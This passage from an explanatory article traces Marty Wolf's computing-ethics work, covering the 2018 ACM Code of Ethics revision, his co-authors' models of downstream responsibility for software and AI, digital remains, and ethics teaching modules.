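Readers also asked why the Code used "should" so often and "must" so rarely. Gotterbarn, Bruckman and colleagues (2018), in *ACM Code of Ethics*, counted 76 uses of "should" in Draft 3 and three of "must". They answered that principles can conflict. An engineer who learns of a dangerous fault may have to choose between keeping a client's secret and warning the public. If the Code used "must" for both principles, the engineer would violate it either way, whereas "should" allows the engineer to put one principle first and explain why.

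Some respondents found "the public good" too vague to mean anything. The task force kept the phrase because a code for the whole world could not list every society and its values. That is a fair reason, but the phrase lets people on both sides of a dispute claim that their position serves the public good.

ACM's council adopted the Code on June 22, 2018, and ACM announced it on July 17.

### Principle 2.5 and machine learning

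The passage closest to the Tay paper is in principle 2.5, on evaluating systems and their risks. It changed from draft to draft:

| Version | Systems that need extraordinary care | Reporting serious risks |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 (2016) | None singled out | Must |
| Draft 2 (2017) | Self-changing systems | Should |
| Draft 3 (2017) | Self-changing systems | Should |
| Final Code (2018) | Machine learning systems | Must |

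In the final text, ACM (2018) asks professionals to take "extraordinary care" to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, or not deploy it.

The final wording covers chatbots with fixed weights, which "self-changing systems" arguably did not. It also departs from the task force's earlier approach, which Gotterbarn and colleagues had described as avoiding the names of specific technologies so that the Code would also apply to later ones.

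Under both principle 2.5 and the Tay paper, developers of unpredictable software owe the public extra care, including after release. The paper sets a much stricter standard, with a controlled trial before release and a review by outsiders, while principle 2.5 lets developers release an unpredictable system if they reassess it frequently. The Code doesn't specify how often. Tay went wrong within hours, so even a daily check would have been too slow.

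Wolf and Miller worked on both texts, but the drafts credit their wording to the whole task force. Gotterbarn told Xconomy, in *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018), that the revision was meant to keep up with technical change rather than respond to specific incidents, so it was not a response to Tay in particular.

### What the Code was for

In July 2018 Wolf explained the Code to Jessica Davis of InformationWeek, a trade publication, in an interview that Bemidji State University reposted. One goal of the Code was to give ACM members something to take to their employers when they face an ethical dilemma. Davis's example was Project Maven, a US military program that used AI to analyze drone images. Google had decided to end its work on the project after several employees quit in protest. Wolf also said people need to watch how a system's use changes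 over time, and mentioned Tay as a hazard machine learning had already produced.

Google's employees could have used the Code to ask the company why any intended harm from Maven was justified and how it would limit other harm. The Code would not have settled whether the project was acceptable. Because it permits defense work, they could not have shown that Maven broke the rules merely by being military.

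An employer can also ignore the Code. ACM, which had nearly 100,000 members in 2018, can discipline or expel them, but it can't discipline the companies they work for. Xconomy reported that ACM wanted to put computing on a par with professions such as medicine and law. But doctors and lawyers generally need a license to practice, and they can tell an employer that following an unethical order would put that license at risk. Most programmers can't make that argument, because they don't need to belong to ACM to work.

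ACM enforces the Code among its members. Expulsion was the only penalty in the 1992 version, but the 2018 version allows milder ones. COPE's report for 2024, published by ACM, names Wolf as the person responsible for investigating and adjudicating complaints, and lists dozens of meetings about them.

*Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) also casts some doubt on whether the Code changes what individuals decide. The researchers gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 dilemmas from software work. They told about half the participants that their imaginary employer built its culture on the ACM Code, and showed them a short version of it. The others heard only that the company had strong ethical standards. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any dilemma.

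Both groups in the experiment had heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured only what the Code adds to a general reminder. It also tested private choices after a brief reading, not whether an employee can use the Code to persuade a manager, which was the use Wolf described.

One result of the study supports teaching from real cases, as Wolf and his co-authors did with Tay. A dilemma in the study resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software cheated on emissions tests. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal were willing to write the cheating software, while some of the other students were. Knowing about the scandal was associated with a different decision, and reading the Code was not, though the group was small and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

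## Responsibility after release, teaching and retirement, 2019 to 2026

In 2003 Wolf and his co-authors thought it too demanding to make open source developers police their users. Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky took a stricter view in *On the Responsibility for Uses of Downstream Software* (2019), which asks when developers share responsibility for what other people do with a program after its release, called downstream use. One of their examples was Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that misused a Facebook programming interface to collect data about Facebook users.

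### Two models of responsibility

Wolf and his co-authors adapted a method that Luciano Floridi devised for harms that many people cause together. Floridi draws a network of everyone whose actions contributed to the harm and traces responsibility back to each of them. He treats whatever they started with, such as existing software, as a given, so no responsibility reaches the people who made it. Wolf and his co-authors call this the Fixed History model. In their alternative, the Chained History model, the software is the product of an earlier network, and responsibility can pass back to its developers.

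If a criminal writes a virus, for example, nobody blames the people who wrote the compiler that turned the code into a working program. The compiler has a fixed history. In the Cambridge Analytica case, Wolf and his coauthors preferred a chained history, which includes Facebook's developers and managers as well as the consulting firm.

The choice between the models depends on five features of the software. At the CEPE conference in 2023, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, in *When AI Moves Downstream*, applied the same features to AI:

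| Feature | Suggests a fixed history | Suggests a chained history | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the hardware | Close, like a printer driver | Distant, like Facebook's interface | Not relevant |
| Risk | Predictable, like a sorting program | Unpredictable, like a program that rewrites itself | Chained |
| Sensitivity of the data | Low, like sums typed into a calculator | High, like pictures of faces | Chained |
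| Control over future users, or knowledge of them | A known, restricted group | Anyone at all | Chained |
| Purpose | General, like a touch-screen driver | Special, like face recognition | Fixed |

The authors meant the features to be weighed against each other, not used as a checklist. For example, the part of an operating system that moves data in and out of memory constantly handles private data but usually can't distinguish it from other data. The authors therefore gave more weight to its closeness to the hardware than to the sensitivity of the data.

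They used theoretical computer science, Wolf's earlier field, to classify risk. They counted software as low-risk if it solves a problem with a "guaranteed solution", roughly one that a computer can solve in polynomial time. Sorting a list qualifies, but assigning new students to dormitory rooms does not, because no assignment is perfect and the developer has to decide whose wishes count most. But polynomial time only measures speed, so software that meets this test can still do harm, for example by sorting loan applicants by an unfair score.

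The rule about control is the most surprising, since people usually hold someone more responsible for what they control. Wolf and his co-authors had in mind a professor who writes software to demonstrate a hacking technique. The professor bears little responsibility for later attacks if he or she shows it only to a class of security professionals and limits its distribution, but much more after posting it on an open website. Control reduces responsibility here because the professor uses it to prevent harm. According to the 2023 paper, developers who make no attempt to limit downstream harm have already failed ethically.

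This reverses part of the 2003 argument, in which a lack of control over users helped to excuse open source developers. By 2023, that lack of control was a reason to hold them more responsible.

### AI and large language models

Three features suggest a chained history for AI. First, Grodzinsky and colleagues call AI inherently risky because it changes as it takes in new information, but this reason does not apply to chatbots whose weights stay fixed between updates. Second, developers choose the training data. Third, they usually have little say over who acquires the system. AI's general-purpose nature suggests the opposite. Grodzinsky and colleagues also distinguish the developer who writes an AI system from the one who trains it, although the same company usually does both for large language models.

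They considered the argument that makers of GPT models, like makers of compilers, should have no responsibility for what people do with their products, because the models have many uses and collect no private data. They replied by citing Emily Bender and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that training data can do harm even when no single item in it is sensitive. If a developer collects text mainly from the parts of the internet where young American men write most, the model will favor their views and leave out those of marginalized groups. Choosing the data is therefore "a sort of programming", and those who choose it share responsibility. Wolf and his coauthors wanted developers to select and document training text deliberately instead of using whatever a web crawler collects.

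This is a good reason to hold a developer responsible for a model's biases. It is a weaker reason when somebody deliberately uses the model to cause harm, because better training data might not have prevented that.

The 2023 paper examines deliberate misuse using a study by David Widder and colleagues, who had interviewed developers of an open source deepfake program. Some disclaimed responsibility, saying that software is only a tool, that someone else would have built it anyway, and that their license, the GNU General Public License, prevented them from restricting its use. Grodzinsky and colleagues rejected such excuses. The project had chosen its license, and other developers in the same study were working to make harmful uses harder and less socially acceptable.

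The philosopher Trystan Goetze compares developers to parents, who may feel ashamed of what their child has done, and feel they should answer for it, without being to blame. Goetze calls this vicarious responsibility. Wolf and his co-authors accepted the idea for some cases, but only if the developers had carefully looked for problems before release and reduced the risks. Otherwise, the developers' responsibility is more direct. For example, a person who writes software to hijack heart pacemakers is fully culpable if someone else uses it to kill.

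### A model that anyone can download

Suppose a company publishes the weights of a general-purpose language model, and a stranger retrains it to write fraudulent messages to elderly people. The stranger is to blame under either model of responsibility. Whether the company shares responsibility depends on the five features.

The company has no more control over the model than the professor had over the hacking software posted on an open website. The risk is also high, because the company can't predict what strangers will do with the model. The company also chose the training data. Only the model's general purpose counts in the company's favor, so the history is chained and the company bears some responsibility.

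How much responsibility the company bears depends on what it did before release. If it had tested how easily someone could retrain the model for fraud, and had taken reasonable steps to make this harder, its responsibility might be only vicarious. If it never checked, it would be more directly responsible. Precautions before release matter especially because the company can't take the weights back, whereas a company that runs a model on its own computers can at least close the fraudster's account.

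The framework is weaker when the chain is longer, for example if the stranger started from a version that a hobbyist had already modified. Wolf and colleagues thought that each added step reduces the original developer's responsibility, because the eventual uses become harder to predict. That is often true, but fraud is a foreseeable use of any model that writes persuasively, however many people have modified it, so those modifications alone should not free a company from responsibility.

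In *On Using a Model for Downstream Responsibility* (2020), Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller also considered the duties of people who deploy software. They discussed the WannaCry attack on Britain's National Health Service, which had not updated its software. They held that users are responsible for harm that an available update would have prevented, provided the developer had handled updates responsibly. If updates come late or regularly break things, the developer shares the responsibility.

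### Everybody's problem

The strongest objection is that a chain with many people in it may leave nobody responsible. Floridi himself had warned that "everybody's problem becomes nobody's responsibility". The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of a study that supports this concern, based on interviews with 27 AI practitioners, from data labelers to builders of finished products. The researchers found that the division of work made it easy for people to disown both the flaws in the components they used and the harm others might do with their product. They compared this with Nike, which at first disowned the sweatshops that made its shoes because a subcontractor ran them.

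In their 2020 paper, Wolf and colleagues proposed "software provenance" as a remedy. Developers would record who wrote each part of a program and when they revised it, preferably in machine-readable form. Automated tools could then trace a fault to its source, and nobody could avoid responsibility because a program's history was obscure. Wolf and colleagues hoped that custom or regulation would make such records universal.

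They also expected some people to see no point in choosing between two diagrams and ask "so what?" They answered that making the choice would force developers and their managers to discuss what they are responsible for.

Provenance would help to establish who took part, but not how to divide the responsibility among them, a problem that the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh raises in an article the authors discuss. In the fraud case, a record might show that the company, the hobbyist and the stranger all worked on the model, but they could still argue about their shares of the responsibility. The stranger would also have a strong reason to delete the record.

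Another weakness is that developers choose the model for themselves, and the Fixed History model suits them better. In interviews described in the 2020 paper, developers of healthcare AI treated the components they used as black boxes and saw no problem with that. An outside reviewer, of the kind Wolf and his co-authors had wanted after Tay, would be more likely to choose impartially.

### Data of the dead

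Scholars disagree about how to understand "digital remains", the online content of dead users. Some see them as an extension of the person, like bones, and others as something the person owned, like a teddy bear, according to Bemidji State University's *Wolf Explores the Ethics of Handling Digital Remains*, which announced a public lecture by Wolf in February 2022.

The difference affects what a service may do with the data. People don't normally sell or discard someone's bones, but an heir may keep a teddy bear, give it away or throw it out. In *Ethical Reflections on Handling Digital Remains* (2022), Wolf, Grodzinsky and Miller approached the question as computing professionals who have to manage the data. They agreed that personhood and respect matter but thought other concerns count against giving the data a special status. Storage harms the environment, and someone has to maintain the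 files, which may reveal private matters. They concluded that services should delete digital remains unless another consideration overrides these reasons. They also suggested thinking of the data as "abandoned digital artifacts".

The philosopher Alexis Elder, who had written a journal editorial with Wolf and Gosia Plotka in 2019, proposed a different approach. In *Data After Death*, Elder (2023) saw the appeal of deletion, which keeps companies from storing and reusing the data of the dead without limit. But Elder also described a man who found his late father's best lap in an old racing game, where a "ghost" car still drove it. The son raced the ghost until he could beat it, then stopped just before the finish line so the game would not erase it.

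Elder drew on the Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, who thought people should accept that death breaks them down into material for other things. On this view, the living may keep and reuse data to remember someone but should not use AI to "resurrect" them. A documentary about the chef Anthony Bourdain used a synthetic copy of his voice to read his words, and many people objected even though his estate had agreed.

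The ghost car was on a console at home, so a rule for online services would not have applied to it. If the lap had been on a company's server, the company could not have known that it mattered to anyone. The exception that Wolf and his co-authors make for overriding considerations could cover such a case, but only if relatives have a chance to object. A service could notify them and wait before deleting. With that addition, deletion is a sensible default, since most old accounts contain nothing that anyone will miss and some contain things their owners wanted to keep private.

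### The 2021 article on AI ethics

*AI Ethics* (Borenstein et al., 2021) appeared in *Computer*, a magazine of the IEEE Computer Society. Wolf wrote it with Grodzinsky, Miller, and Jason Borenstein and Ayanna Howard of the Georgia Institute of Technology. They searched Google Scholar for titles that mention both AI and ethics, and found one from 1985, 21 from 2016 and 334 from 2019.

They reminded readers that the subject is much older than this burst of interest. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who had worked on the automatic control of guns in the Second World War, was writing in 1948 about the potential of computing machines for good and evil. Novels, plays and films had also explored the subject for decades while scholars paid it little attention. The authors came closest to criticizing recent writers when they warned that small details and "overhyped speculations" could crowd out the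 important issues.

The rest of the article covers three such issues. Borenstein and Howard argued that the people who design AI are too alike, and that other disciplines, poorer regions and the public should take part. Miller asked whether society should ever treat an AI system as a person, and argued that this is a decision for people to make rather than a scientific fact to be discovered.

On research, Wolf and Grodzinsky repeated the Tay paper's call for review boards. They added that review would be difficult because computer scientists are not used to thinking about human subjects, and members of existing boards may not understand AI well enough to judge its risks. They also thought that some AI should not exist, and that no project should go ahead without "a clear and convincing argument" that it will leave humanity better off.

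Few ordinary products could pass that test. The makers of a program that sorts holiday photos could show that it is harmless and that some people like it, but they could hardly show that humanity needs it. The test is more reasonable for systems that could do serious harm.

### Ethics in programming assignments

Wolf also tried to change how students learn to write software. In April 2019 Bemidji State received $150,000 as one of 17 first-stage winners of the Responsible Computer Science Challenge (Scott, 2019, *Bemidji State Receives $150,000 To Incorporate Ethics Into Computer Science*). Mozilla, Omidyar Network, Schmidt Futures and Craig Newmark Philanthropies ran the $3.5 million program, which encouraged universities to put ethics into existing computing courses.

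The Mozilla Foundation lists three teaching modules from Bemidji State University. One covers ethical design and the philosophy of technology, and another covers the cypherpunks, a grassroots movement of the early 1990s. Wolf and Colleen Greer wrote the materials for the third, *Adding Responsible CS to a Programming Assignment* (2022), which instructors can attach to almost any programming task. Students use its template to reflect on how their program affects people and how they might take responsibility for those effects. It builds on a guide from COPE, ACM's ethics committee, and comes with two grading schemes, one for beginners and one for students who have done such exercises before.

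Wolf helped to evaluate another group's assignment that closely combines ethics with programming. In Bemidji State University's *Developers as Prioritizers* (2022), the evaluators describe the assignment, a first-year lab based on the Moral Machine, an online game from MIT in which players decide whom a car should kill. Students play it repeatedly, work out their own moral priorities, write a program that follows those priorities, and check whether it makes the same decisions they did.

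A student who usually saves children might give each child two points and each adult one, and program the car to spare the group with more points. In a choice between three adults and one child, the program would save the adults. If the student would have saved the child, the rule is wrong, and the student has to decide what the right rule is. The evaluators noted that the game includes details a driver could hardly notice before a crash, and that instructors have to write their own learning goals and grading tools.

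The same network of teachers evaluated Wolf and Greer's module in December 2021. In Bemidji State University's *RCS in Programming Assignments* (2022), they judged it useful wherever students develop software and found its grading scheme clear. But they thought that it gave instructors little step-by-step help and that students needed a clearer statement of the learning goals and an introduction to ethical reflection.

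The evaluation assesses the teaching material but contains no numbers and does not measure how many students used the material or what they learned. It therefore can't show whether practice with the template affects students' later decisions more than reading the ACM Code did in McNamara and colleagues' experiment. It was also not independent, since Wolf and Greer both contributed to it.

Wolf promoted the approach beyond Bemidji by writing the *Teaching Responsible Computing Playbook* with 31 others, according to Bemidji State University (2021). At a computer science education conference in 2022, he and three colleagues presented a session subtitled "Every Course Has a Role to Play" (dblp).

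### Department chair and retirement

Wolf chaired the Department of Mathematics and Computer Science at Bemidji State University in 2021, when the university's *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) announced the article in *Computer*. On his university web page, he writes that he has retired and is now professor emeritus, but he does not say when he retired. The university still described him as a professor when it announced the February 2022 lecture, so he probably retired after that.

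Wolf remained active in ACM as chair of its Committee on Professional Ethics, with a term running to June 30, 2026. His *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* covered the year to June 2024. Miller and Grodzinsky were also members of the committee.

Wolf published two papers on AI in 2024. One was the revision of the trust model for generative chatbots. The other, "Ethical Issues From Emerging AI Applications: Harms Are Happening", appeared in *Computer* in February, and its co-authors included Grodzinsky and Miller. The bibliography at csauthors.net lists nothing by Wolf after 2024, and no public statement by Wolf on AI from 2025 or 2026 has been found.
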